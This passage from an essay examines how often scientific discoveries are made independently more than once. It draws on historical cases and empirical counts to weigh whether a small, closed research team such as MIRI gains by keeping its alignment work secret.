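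Three people each worked out non-Euclidean geometry in the early nineteenth century. Nikolai Lobachevsky published it in Russian in 1829–30, in a journal of the University of Kazan. János Bolyai, a Hungarian army officer, had the main ideas by 1823. His father Farkas, also a mathematician, urged him to publish quickly because ideas tend to appear in several places at once. János's account came out in 1832 as an appendix to Farkas's textbook. Carl Friedrich Gauss, the most respected mathematician in Europe, had reached similar conclusions but discussed them only in private, partly because he feared an outcry. When Farkas sent him the appendix, Gauss replied that he could not praise it because that would be praising himself, and János never published mathematics again.

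This case is the best support for Soares's remark about isolation. Kazan and provincial Hungary were far from the centers of European mathematics, and both men saw what generations of better-connected mathematicians had missed. Both had links to Gauss, who had been a university friend of Farkas and a pupil of Lobachevsky's teacher. But nobody has shown that the crucial idea reached them through these links.

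The new geometry took about forty years to gain wide acceptance. Mathematicians began to take it seriously in the 1860s, when Gauss's letters on the subject were published after his death. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami constructed a model of the new geometry inside Euclid's, which showed that a contradiction in the new geometry would imply one in Euclid's. Bolyai and Lobachevsky had published in obscure places, which was not enough to win acceptance, and a public endorsement by Gauss might have brought it decades earlier.

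### Computability in 1936

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement in first-order logic, a basic formal language for mathematics, is valid. A mathematician could show that such a procedure existed by writing it down, but proving that none existed required an adequate definition of "mechanical procedure", which nobody had. This is the closest historical case to deconfusion, since the main obstacle was that mathematicians could not precisely define a concept they all used.

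Alonzo Church worked on the question at Princeton with his students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser. Kleene and Rosser proved that Church's original system of logic was inconsistent, but its lambda calculus, a notation for defining functions, survived. Church proposed that the calculable functions were exactly those definable in the lambda calculus. Kurt Gödel, then visiting Princeton, told him that the proposal was unsatisfactory. Church and Kleene then showed that the lambda calculus gave the same functions as a definition Gödel had presented in his lectures. In 1936 Church published his proposal and used it to prove that Hilbert and Ackermann's procedure could not exist.

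Alan Turing learned of the problem from Max Newman's lectures at Cambridge in 1935 and worked on it alone for about a year. He started by asking what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. She looks at a few symbols at a time, is in one of a limited number of states of mind, and on that basis writes something, moves to another part of the page or changes her state. Turing defined a simple machine that does the same. He then proved that no machine of this kind can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever print a particular symbol. If Hilbert and Ackermann's procedure existed, one could use it to decide this, so it does not exist.

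Turing showed Newman a draft in the spring of 1936, shortly before Church's work reached Cambridge. Newman wrote to Church that Turing had been working without supervision or criticism, and asked for help bringing him to Princeton "so that he should not develop into a confirmed solitary". Turing added an appendix proving that his definition and Church's were equivalent, and moved to Princeton that autumn.

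Emil Post, in New York, submitted a paper that October describing a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks or erases them according to fixed instructions. This model was almost the same as Turing's machine, though Post did not know about Turing's work. By about 1921 Post had also reached many of the ideas for which Gödel, Church and Turing later became famous. He did not publish them, partly because he thought he needed a fuller analysis and partly because of mental illness. His account of this early work came out in 1965, eleven years after his death.

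Turing's year alone seems to have helped. He took a fresh approach, and his analysis convinced Gödel where Church's had not. But he worked alone only briefly, after hearing the question in an open lecture, and he published as soon as he could. Church's group was small and open, and criticism from students and a visitor improved its work. Because Turing's and Church's definitions agreed, mathematicians also had a reason to think they had found the right concept, rather than just become more confident in a wrong one. A closed team could use the same test, but only if it eventually compared its concepts with those of people who had worked separately.

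### Cavendish's unpublished experiments

Henry Cavendish was a rich and extremely shy English scientist who published some of his work and left much of the rest in manuscript. In the early 1770s he placed one metal sphere inside another, connected them, and charged the outer one. After breaking the connection, he found no detectable charge on the inner sphere. This is the result expected if the force between charges falls off as the square of the distance, since with any other power some charge would have moved inward. Charles-Augustin Coulomb published this inverse-square law in 1785. Around 1781 Cavendish also discovered Ohm's law, judging the strength of currents by the shocks they gave him. Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

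Cavendish mixed with other scientists, regularly attending meetings of the Royal Society and dining with its members. Maxwell edited his electrical papers in 1879, and the biographical entry *Maxwell James Clerk* calls the edition "a classic of scientific editing". By then other people had already found the main results, so the papers were of historical interest. Other scientists had waited more than a decade for one law and more than four decades for the other, and Cavendish's secrecy had no evident benefit to anyone but himself.

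### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ and in public

Cryptography offers the clearest case of a discovery made both inside and outside a closed organization. In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Delivering keys was expensive for armed forces with more and more radios, but specialists assumed it was unavoidable.

James Ellis, an engineer at the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, came to doubt this after reading a wartime report from the American telephone company Bell. It described a scheme in which the recipient of a call adds noise to the line and later subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, yet the caller needs no secret. In January 1970 Ellis wrote an internal report showing that something similar was possible in principle for coded messages. He had no mathematical operation that would do it, and GCHQ's mathematicians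 failed to find one for more than three years.

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973 with a background in number theory. A colleague described Ellis's problem to him, and he solved it in one evening. In his scheme, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, *n*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *n*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. With the primes 5 and 7, *n* is 35, and the message 2 is sent as 18, the remainder when 2 to the 35th power is divided by 35. Someone who knows the primes can work out that the exponent 11 recovers the message, since 18 to the 11th power leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 35. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find them from *n* with an ordinary computer.

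Cocks's friend Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a related way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. He described a first version in January 1974 but put off writing up a simpler one until August 1976, because he had come to doubt whether the whole theory was secure. GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency, about the discoveries but did not use them at the time, because the calculations were too slow on existing equipment.

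Meanwhile, others were working in the open. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a way of agreeing on a key in public. His instructor did not see the point, and a journal rejected his paper, which did not appear until 1978. Whitfield Diffie toured the United States looking for anybody willing to talk about cryptography, then joined Martin Hellman at Stanford. In November 1976 they published a method of key exchange essentially the same as Williamson's simpler version. They also described public-key encryption but, like Ellis, had no working example. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT read their paper and looked for one. Rivest and Shamir proposed schemes and Adleman broke them, until in April 1977 they found RSA, which he could not break. Cocks's scheme is a special case of RSA.

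GCHQ acknowledged its work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Ellis had been about five years ahead of Diffie, and Cocks about three and a half years ahead of RSA. If GCHQ's aim was to keep the idea from others, secrecy gained it only those few years. A closed team's chances of keeping a discovery to itself for longer depend on how often others make it independently. Secrecy also slowed GCHQ's own work. Nearly four years passed between Ellis's report and Cocks's solution, whereas the MIT group found one about five months after Diffie and Hellman's publication. The comparison is not exact, because GCHQ's mathematicians had other duties. But Cocks solved the problem in one evening once he heard it, and secrecy kept it from many number theorists outside the agency.

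Diffie and Hellman also realized that the same kind of mathematics could provide digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson do not seem to have proposed this. After 1977, open publication gave rise to an academic field that invented and attacked such systems, which businesses later used to secure internet transactions. Williamson's doubts about security were reasonable when only a few people had tried to break the scheme. Decades of public attacks have since given engineers much better evidence about which versions to trust.

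### Wiles and the missing step

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is probably the best modern example of the benefits of working in private. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet showed that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about a family of equations called elliptic curves. Wiles, a professor at Princeton, began working on this conjecture and for years told almost nobody but his wife, because he thought such a famous problem would attract too many spectators for him to concentrate. He still followed other people's research, and one of the methods he tried came from recent work by Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach.

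In early 1993 Wiles confided in a colleague, Nicholas Katz, and arranged a lecture course so that Katz could check part of the argument. The students did not know what the lectures were for and soon dropped out. Katz found nothing seriously wrong, and Wiles announced the proof that June. Katz then became one of the referees and spent the summer going through the manuscript line by line. He asked about a step that Wiles could not justify. Wiles tried for months to repair it, again mostly in private, and then brought in his former student Richard Taylor. They found a way around the gap in September 1994, and the completed proof appeared in 1995.

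This case supports Soares's claim about attention quite strongly, because a very able person worked for seven years without having to explain himself and did most of what was needed. It also shows that a sympathetic insider can miss a serious error while listening to the author explain the argument, and find it when his task is to check every line. A closed team could appoint such a checker. But mathematicians generally agree on when a proof has a gap, and researchers agree much less on whether someone has become less confused about agency.

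### Mendel's neglected paper

Publishing a result does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brno who had studied physics and botany in Vienna, spent eight years crossing pea plants. He found that about three-quarters of the offspring of hybrids showed one form of a trait and the rest showed the other. He explained this by supposing that each plant has two hereditary factors for the trait and passes on one at random. He lectured on the work in 1865 and published it in the local natural history society's journal in 1866.

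Libraries across Europe received the journal, and Mendel wrote to Carl Nägeli, a leading botanist. Nägeli was unconvinced and encouraged him to study hawkweed. Unluckily, hawkweed often produces seed without fertilization, so it does not follow the same pattern. Few people cited the paper until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported similar results and recognized that Mendel had been first.

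Mendel's paper was clear, so half-formed ideas don't explain the delay. Nobody with the right skills took the work seriously and carried it further, as Maxwell had done in the earlier case. A team that releases its results only once they are mature may have the same problem if nobody else is interested in its questions by then. But because Mendel had published, later scientists could find his paper and use his explanation.

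### The failures that are missing

All of these cases are famous, most of them because somebody succeeded. Farkas Bolyai spent years trying to prove the parallel postulate and begged his son not to waste his life on it. Historians remember his failure mainly because his son solved the problem. Many others must have worked alone for decades, found nothing and left no papers that anyone kept. A public research group that fails at least leaves publications.

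This makes it impossible to work out a success rate from case histories. Suppose ten of a thousand people working in isolation make a major discovery, and so do ten of a hundred people working in close contact with others. A historian who collects discoveries will find ten from each group and may conclude that isolation works just as well, although the isolated people were ten times less likely to succeed. Case histories can also understate how often closed teams succeed, since some of their discoveries may still be secret. Any collection made before 1997, for example, would have missed GCHQ's work.

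The cases can still rule out some strong claims. Conceptual progress is possible in isolation, as Bolyai and Lobachevsky showed, and under temporary secrecy. Secrecy is not necessary, though, since Faraday, Church and Turing worked without it. The table below gives a rough coding of each case, with insularity the hardest property to judge. Every case counts as small, but this tells us little because histories usually credit discoveries to a few named people.

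| Case | Small | Closed | Insular | Made once or more than once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faraday and Henry on induction | Yes | No | No, though Henry was remote | More than once |
| Archimedes' method | Yes | No, but later lost | No | More than once |
| Darwin | Yes | Mostly, for twenty years | No | More than once |
| Wallace | Yes | No | No, though remote | More than once |
| Gauss on geometry | Yes | Yes, apart from private letters | No | More than once |
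| Bolyai and Lobachevsky | Yes | No | Partly | More than once |
| Church's group | Yes | No | No | More than once |
| Turing | Yes | No | Partly, for about a year | More than once |
| Post's early work | Yes | Yes, in effect | Largely | More than once |
| Cavendish's electrical work | Yes | Mostly | No | More than once |
| GCHQ | Yes | Yes | Partly | More than once |
| Diffie, Hellman, Merkle and RSA | Yes | No | No | More than once |
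| Wiles | Yes | For seven years | No | Once |
| Mendel | Yes | No, but ignored | No | More than once |

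## How often discoveries are made more than once

Only one of the discoveries in these case histories, Wiles's proof, has a single discoverer. If most discoveries are like the others, a closed team should expect outsiders to find what it withholds, perhaps within a few years. But these discoveries are famous, and more people may have been looking for them than for ordinary ones. To judge how long a secret would last, one needs to know how often somebody else makes the same discovery, including less famous ones.

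### Merton's thesis

Sociologists first approached the question by compiling lists. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 cases in which two or more people had independently made the same invention or discovery at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it does not depend on any single inventor.

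Robert Merton, a sociologist of science at Columbia University, argued in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that multiples, discoveries made independently by two or more people or groups, are the normal case and not the curious coincidence most people take them for. He collected 264 cases, by the economist Carolyn Stein's count. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that singletons, discoveries made only once, are the ones that need a special explanation.

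In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The second condition matters a great deal for a small team, because it fails if hardly anyone else is working on the team's problem. Merton also pointed out that people had kept rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery itself. Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein had all remarked on it, so the hypothesis was "confirmed by its own history".

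Singletons are an obvious difficulty for the thesis. Merton's defenders can answer that publication stops rivals. If three people are close to a result and one publishes it, the other two usually turn to something else, and historians record one discoverer. This must often be true, but it makes the thesis very hard to refute, since one can describe any singleton as a multiple that publication interrupted. Unpublished discoveries are a better test because nothing interrupts the rivals. Cavendish's electrical work supports the thesis, since other people did find his main results. However, historians recognize an unpublished discovery mostly when somebody has since made it again, so they are likely to overlook those that nobody has repeated.

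In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley cites surveys of hundreds of significant inventions and concludes that two or more teams arrived at almost all of them at nearly the same time. He adds that the few exceptions often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

### Why a list cannot give a rate

Ogburn and Thomas collected only multiples, so nobody can calculate a rate from their list of 148. Finding 148 multiples among 200 discoveries would mean a far higher rate than finding them among 200,000. The economist Matt Clancy makes this objection in *How common is independent discovery?* and concludes that such lists prove only that multiples are possible.

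It is also often unclear whether two people discovered the same thing. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, applies the term "multiple discovery" to people who independently express a "similar" theory, model or invention, and similarity is a matter of degree. Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons both invented "the steam turbine" in the early 1880s, but their turbines were of different types. Church and Turing gave equivalent definitions of a mechanical procedure, yet Gödel accepted only Turing's as a convincing analysis. Whether each case is a multiple or a singleton depends on how broadly one describes the discovery. Merton widened the category further by including people who unknowingly repeated what others had found years before.

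In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, estimated what share of inventions were made more than once. He took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for rival inventors of each one. He counted an earlier written description only if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, and he tried to exclude copies. For example, he did not count Thomas Hancock's vulcanized rubber because Hancock apparently began by studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

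Potter found some kind of parallel effort for 105 of the inventions, or 55 percent. For 72 of them, or 38 percent, more than one inventor succeeded or nearly did. The share varied little between kinds of invention and showed no clear trend over time. He made many judgment calls, and he generally accepted historians' claims that two efforts were independent. His figures cover only inventions now regarded as historic.

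### Counting ordinary discoveries

In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and asked whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. By Clancy's account, 63 percent said this had happened at least once, and 1.2 percent said it had already happened to their current project. If scientists are on average halfway through a project when surveyed, rivals will scoop about twice that share of projects, roughly 2.5 percent, before they are finished.

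The high rate of being scooped at least once in a career is compatible with the much lower rate per project. A scientist who runs a 2.5 percent risk on each of forty projects has about a 64 percent chance of being scooped at least once. People who hear many scientists complain of being scooped may therefore overestimate the risk to any one project.

The most careful count comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, an archive to which journals require authors to submit their structures before publication. The archive keeps each structure hidden until the paper appears, usually two to six months later, and releases it after a year if no paper does. It also groups similar proteins. Hill and Stein could therefore find cases where two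 teams had submitted structures of the same or very similar proteins before either result was public.

In one of these races, a team at the University of California, Irvine submitted the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein on 27 March 2013. A team in Leiden, which had collected its data seven months before Irvine did, submitted the same structure a week later. Irvine's result became public in June, while the Leiden paper was still under review. Since the Leiden team had already finished, the structure would almost certainly have become known soon without Irvine.

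Hill and Stein identified 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. They involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent, and a team had about a 3 percent chance of losing a race between submission and publication. Clancy, working from a 2020 draft by Hill and Stein, puts the share of proteins with more than one independent discoverer at 2.9 percent. Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance of losing a race between submission and publication. The average answer was 27 percent, about nine times the measured rate, which is a good reason not to rely on researchers' own impressions of how close their rivals are.

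Structural biology is a useful comparison for closed teams because it is secretive. Four-fifths of the biologists Hill and Stein surveyed said they rarely or never share findings before publication, and most losing teams learned of their rivals only near the end. In a more open field, someone who hears that a rival is ahead can switch to another problem, so there may be fewer duplicates to count even if just as many people could have made the discovery.

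Structural biology is a poor comparison in another way. Two competent teams that study the same protein will report nearly the same shape. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where several papers on the effects of a higher minimum wage may appear close together, but the first does not make the others redundant because they differ in method and setting. Research on the foundations of agency is even further from structural biology, because people disagree about what the questions are. Two teams working on the same confusion could easily produce different concepts, and it might take years to see whether they had found the same thing.

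The remaining counts, all as reported in Clancy's review, use text, citations and patents. Painter and colleagues listed the technical words that appeared in evolutionary medicine articles from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new ones from 2007 to 2011. Of the 3,488 new words that were used again in a later year, 197, or 5.6 percent, first appeared in two or more papers in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks the real rate of independent introduction is nearer 2 or 3 percent. A new word usually meant somebody had borrowed a concept from another field. Borrowing is one of the easier kinds of conceptual progress, and it might produce more duplicates than inventing a concept would.

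Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together inside the same parentheses, as they do when both papers established the same point. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. That is a few hundredths of a percent as many pairs as papers, but most papers could not qualify, because both papers in a pair needed at least five citations and at least three papers citing them together had to be available in full. Hill and Stein note that the method also misses races in which the loser gave up or hardly anyone cited the losing paper. Bikard's pairs are therefore better for studying what multiples are like than for estimating how common they are.

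The lowest estimate comes from patents. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office could open an interference proceeding to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, which gives a rate of 0.02 percent. He also estimates how often later inventors repeat an invention. Over ten years, examiners cited about 14 percent of a large sample of patents when rejecting later applications for lack of novelty, and at most 57 percent of such rejections were fatal to the application. Multiplying the two gives about 8 percent a decade. Clancy gives this number little weight because some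 of the rejected applicants had probably copied the earlier patent, and many other inventors must have searched the records and given up before applying.

These rates range from 0.02 percent to about 5 percent, mostly because the researchers counted different things. An interference requires two applicants who both pursue a legal claim, while a race in the Protein Data Bank requires only two submissions. Even the highest rate is far below Potter's 38 percent.

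### Important problems attract more rivals

The most likely reason for the gap is that Potter studied historic inventions, while the others mostly studied ordinary work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model how scientists choose projects and argue that the projects with the highest scientific potential are the most competitive because they draw the most entrants. To test this, they estimated how many citations a protein's structure would attract, using only facts available before anyone began work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. More teams worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations. According to Clancy, the most popular group of proteins in their data received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group.

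Other evidence also suggests that important discoveries are more likely to be made more than once. Papers on proteins with several independent discoverers received an average of 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for proteins with one. In Hagstrom's survey, heavily cited scientists were more likely to have been beaten to a result, even after he allowed for how much they had published. Valuable patents also lead to more rejections of later applications.

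Clancy distinguishes ideas that look important beforehand from ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterward. The first kind has many potential discoverers, but the second has so few that if one gives up, the next may not come along for a very long time. Potter doubts that this is a serious weakness in technological progress, because multiple discoveries are common throughout his list, which includes inventions that people valued only later, such as electrical induction. He calls this weak evidence, since he did not separate the two groups and compare them. Induction is also an odd example of a neglected idea, because Faraday was deliberately looking for it and Henry found it independently.

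Agent foundations seems to fall between Clancy's two kinds. MIRI thought its questions were extremely important and said so publicly, but few other researchers agreed enough to work on them. Rivals take up a problem when they believe that it matters and that they can make progress on it.

### From a rate to a waiting time

Besides how often two groups finish together, a closed team also needs to know how long the second discovery would take if the first stayed secret. In Clancy's rough calculation, if the chance that somebody else publishes an idea in any given year is *p*, the chance that nobody publishes it for twenty years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This is 54 percent when *p* is 3 percent and 67 percent when *p* is 2 percent, so an ordinary discovery would have less than even odds of a second discoverer within two decades. For an important idea, with *p* at 10 percent, the chance that nobody publishes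 it for twenty years is 12 percent.

By the same formula, the chance of a second discovery reaches one half after about thirty-four years at 2 percent a year, about twenty-three years at 3 percent, and between six and seven years at 10 percent. These figures are one way to express a discoverer's counterfactual contribution, meaning how much later, if ever, someone else would have made the discovery.

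The annual rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Clancy assumes that a project takes one year and carries a 2 to 3 percent risk over that time. He notes that if the same risk covers two years, the chance that nobody finds the idea in twenty years rises to between 74 and 82 percent. But the 3 percent in Hill and Stein's data covers only the last two to six months of a project, when the work is done and the team is waiting to publish. If that risk continued, it would be 6 to 17 percent a year, and the chance of no second discovery in twenty years would be only 3 to 30 percent. These figures overstate the long-term risk. Rivals may start on a protein at the same time because a new method has just made it feasible, so the risk could fall sharply once those teams have finished. Still, the best data on multiples are compatible with much faster rediscovery than Clancy's central estimate.

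An average rate also hides differences between ideas. Suppose nine ideas in ten have a 1 percent chance of a second discoverer each year and the tenth has a 20 percent chance. The average is 2.9 percent. If every idea had that average rate, 56 percent would still lack a second discoverer after twenty years. In the mixed case, 74 percent would, because most of the ideas are unlikely to be found again, while the popular tenth are nearly certain to be. Clancy thinks science as a whole is similar, with a lot of built-in redundancy for the most important ideas but not for the details.

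Both calculations assume that the risk stays the same from year to year, but Clancy says it could rise or fall. An idea may become easier to find as related knowledge grows, or people may become less likely to look for it if the field moves on to other problems.

### The ideas that nobody finds

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, and Dean Simonton, a psychologist, showed that chance alone can produce many multiples. Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people who each grab one of a thousand apples on a tree. Suppose each apple is an idea that could be found. Two or three people will grab some of the apples, which represent multiples, and nobody will grab others, which represent discoveries that are never made.

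Each person has a 999/1,000 chance of missing a given apple, so the chance that all thousand people miss it is (999/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. More generally, if people find an idea *m* times on average, and each find is independent of the others, the chance that exactly *k* people find it is close to the Poisson probability *e*⁻ᵐ*m*ᵏ/*k*!, where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. The chance that nobody finds it is about *e*⁻ᵐ.

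| Average finds per idea (*m*) | Nobody finds it | One finder | More than one finder | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If *m* is 1, people miss 37 percent of the ideas they could have found. But 42 percent of the discoveries they do make are multiples, so a historian might well agree with Merton that discoveries are inevitable. Potter's figure of 38 percent corresponds to an *m* of about 0.9, with 41 percent of ideas missed. If only 3 percent of discoveries are multiples, as in the counts of ordinary science, *m* is about 0.06, and people miss about sixteen ideas for every one they find. Merton's thesis would require an *m* of 3 or more, and then about five discoveries in six would be multiples.

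These figures for missed ideas are uncertain. The counts of ordinary science mostly cover people who finished within a year of one another, so an idea that everybody missed in that time may still turn up later. The model also gives every idea the same *m*, though some attract far more people than others, and it ignores the fact that scientists change their plans when they hear about each other's successes and failures. Several versions of the model that include such communication, or that make some ideas harder than others, produce the same distribution of double and triple discoveries as the simple version but give different numbers of ideas that nobody finds. Multiples are therefore good evidence about ideas that many people work on, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

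In this model, an individual or team can make much difference even when multiples are frequent, contrary to what people sometimes argue. An *m* of 1 makes multiples very frequent, but more than a third of potential discoveries still have exactly one finder, as do over half of those that somebody makes. Without that finder, the discovery would not happen.

### Multiples and the case for a closed team

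Co-discoverers have often succeeded without direct contact, which gives some support to Soares's view that a small group can do without constant exchange with outsiders. If solving a problem required collaborating with everyone else working on it, no two people or groups could solve it independently.

But independence of this kind is quite limited. Merton argued that two people on different continents make the same discovery because they have learned from the same earlier work and their field has led them to the same problem. He called the "Robinson Crusoe of science" a figment, and thought that even the loneliest researchers depend on a worldwide community. He also cited a survey of American psychologists by K. E. Clark, in which the especially productive ones were more likely than a comparison group to say that they cared about the judgment of outstanding psychologists elsewhere, and not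 mainly that of their immediate colleagues.

Merton's argument is a stronger objection to ignoring outside research than to not publishing. A closed team that reads what others publish, as GCHQ's cryptographers did, shares their background knowledge without adding to it. Others lose little if one small team doesn't publish, but if every team in a field did the same, each would have much less to read.

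Independent discovery also limits how long secrecy can work. At 10 percent a year, a team that withholds an idea has an even chance of keeping it secret for six or seven years, which is close to the lead GCHQ had. At 2 or 3 percent, it could expect to keep it secret for decades. MIRI's safety argument depends on the rate of rediscovery among people who would use the idea to build more powerful AI. There are very many of them, and they have strong reasons to look for anything that improves their systems, so an insight on an obvious route to better performance would probably not stay secret for long. An idea that AI developers have no reason to look for could stay secret much longer, but a team would also find it hard to recognize such an idea as dangerous. Soares worried about this kind of idea when he compared alignment insights to probability theory.

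When the rate of rediscovery is low, withholding an idea delays both its harms and its benefits for longer. This raises the stakes of the decision to publish, but the team still has to judge whether the idea would do more good than harm.

Soares expected some outsiders to waste effort rediscovering what MIRI already knew. If he was right that hardly anyone was on the same path, little effort should have been wasted this way. The greater loss would be that nobody else had the results. A team with no rivals makes the largest counterfactual contribution when it succeeds, so it also deprives others of the most when it withholds the result. MIRI could not easily claim both that its work was unlike anyone else's and that other researchers would lose little by not seeing it, unless the work was still too immature to use. Soares did say that much of it was, but this defense applies only until the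 ideas mature.

Having no rivals also makes mistakes harder to find. A team that is alone in working on a problem cannot expect the kind of confirmation that Church and Turing gave each other. It needs other checks, and the most obvious one is to show its work to outsiders.

### The case for studying singletons

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued on LessWrong that a researcher who wants to make a difference should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. His reasoning was that if someone else would have found the result a few months later, the discoverer changed very little. He agreed that multiples are the right examples for learning which parts of history were bound to happen. He noted that Wikipedia has a long list of multiples but that nobody seemed to have made a list of singletons, and he asked readers for examples.

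His argument fits Soares's strategy well, since MIRI also wanted to work on problems that other people were neglecting. But the argument does not by itself favor secrecy or isolation. One reader suggested the example of the geneticist Barbara McClintock, who inferred in the 1940s that some genetic elements move about the chromosomes. Most of her colleagues dismissed the idea until molecular biologists confirmed it decades later. The Carnegie Institution gave her a permanent post with no teaching, which protected her from pressure to do work her peers would approve of. She did not have to keep her research secret to have that protection.

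Another reader pointed out that singletons, discoveries made only once, are hard to verify. Once a discovery is public and accepted, nobody has a reason to make it again, so we can't tell who else was about to make it. The exceptions are discoveries that everybody ignored for a long time. Nobody repeated Mendel's for thirty-four years, but his lead had little effect because hardly anyone used his work in the meantime.

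Readers disagree about Albert Einstein's discoveries, which shows how much these judgments depend on detail. Einstein thought special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905, since Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics. General relativity looks like a better candidate for a singleton, a discovery made only once. David Hilbert and Gunnar Nordström came close to it, but arguably only because they were following Einstein's work as he did it. If so, simply counting names would treat some people who relied on the first discoverer's work as independent rivals.

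One of the suggestions, logical induction, came from MIRI's own work. A reader with some background in logic had assumed that no computable procedure could assign sensible probabilities to arbitrary mathematical statements, but logical induction changed their mind. The reader named several lines of earlier research it drew on, including work on betting and on combining expert opinions, but judged that nobody else had been close. This is an informal opinion from a sympathetic forum. If it is correct, MIRI's best candidate for a discovery made only once came from the period when the institute still published by default.

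Secrecy clearly did preserve a lead for Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who first saw microorganisms in the seventeenth century. He kept his method of making lenses to himself, and many years passed before other people generally had microscopes as powerful. He had few competitors, as a closed team in a neglected field would. The delay does not seem to have benefited anyone else.

A discovery can also be valuable without being a singleton. One reader imagined a series of important discoveries that people must make in order, one each year. Making next year's discovery now brings every later one forward by a year, even if a rival was only a year behind. If each discovery is worth a billion dollars a year, the gain is a billion dollars every year for as long as the series continues. Soares also thought that deconfusions come in series, which gave MIRI a reason to value speed even on problems where it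 had competitors. But the later discoveries come sooner only if the people who would make them know about the first, so a closed team that withholds its result speeds up only the steps it can take itself.

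## What happened when research communities were cut off from each other

Wars, boycotts and changes in the law have altered who could see whose work, for reasons that had little to do with its quality. This makes them better evidence of how access to other people's work affects research than case histories or counts of repeated discoveries, which don't show how a researcher's work would have gone with more or less access. Economists call such events natural experiments, and compare researchers who were strongly affected with similar researchers who were less affected.

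### The First World War and the boycott of German science

The First World War split the leading scientific countries into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, published a manifesto supporting their country's military actions. After the war, Allied scientists barred colleagues from the Central countries from their associations and most international meetings. The boycott formally ended in June 1926.

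Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how much contact the two camps lost. According to the dates Harvard's librarians stamped on arriving journal issues, a German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The delivery time for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Germany had sent large delegations to the International Congress of Mathematicians, but the organizers invited no Germans in 1920 or 1924.

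Iaria and colleagues then took papers from 160 leading journals and sorted their references to recent work by whether the cited authors were from the same country, another country in the same camp, or the other camp. After 1914, the share of references going to the other camp fell by 0.22 relative to the share going to home research, and the share going to friendly foreign countries fell by 0.07 on the same measure. They describe the first fall as a decline of about 85 percent, which overstates the break because part of the 0.22 is a rise in citations of home research. Since the three shares sum to one, these estimates imply that the other camp's share fell from about 26 percent before the war to an average of about 13 percent after 1914, with a low of about 7 percent around the end of the war.

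Scientists had probably not seen many of the newer enemy papers. If they had been reading enemy papers and refusing to cite them, they would probably have cited fewer from before the war too, but they did not.

The two camps' research topics also became less similar. Iaria and colleagues compared the titles of papers using latent semantic analysis, which treats words as related if they appear in similar contexts, so a title about manifolds can resemble one about topology even if they share no words. After 1914, a paper's similarity to its closest match from the other camp fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to its similarity to its closest match from home. Leaving out chemistry, the field most involved in weapons research, made little difference.

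Clancy reads this as a sign that scientists in the two camps were working on different things rather than independently making the same discoveries. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes a separate group will think of something new, but Iaria and colleagues point out that such divergence is not necessarily good or bad for science.

### What the separated scientists produced

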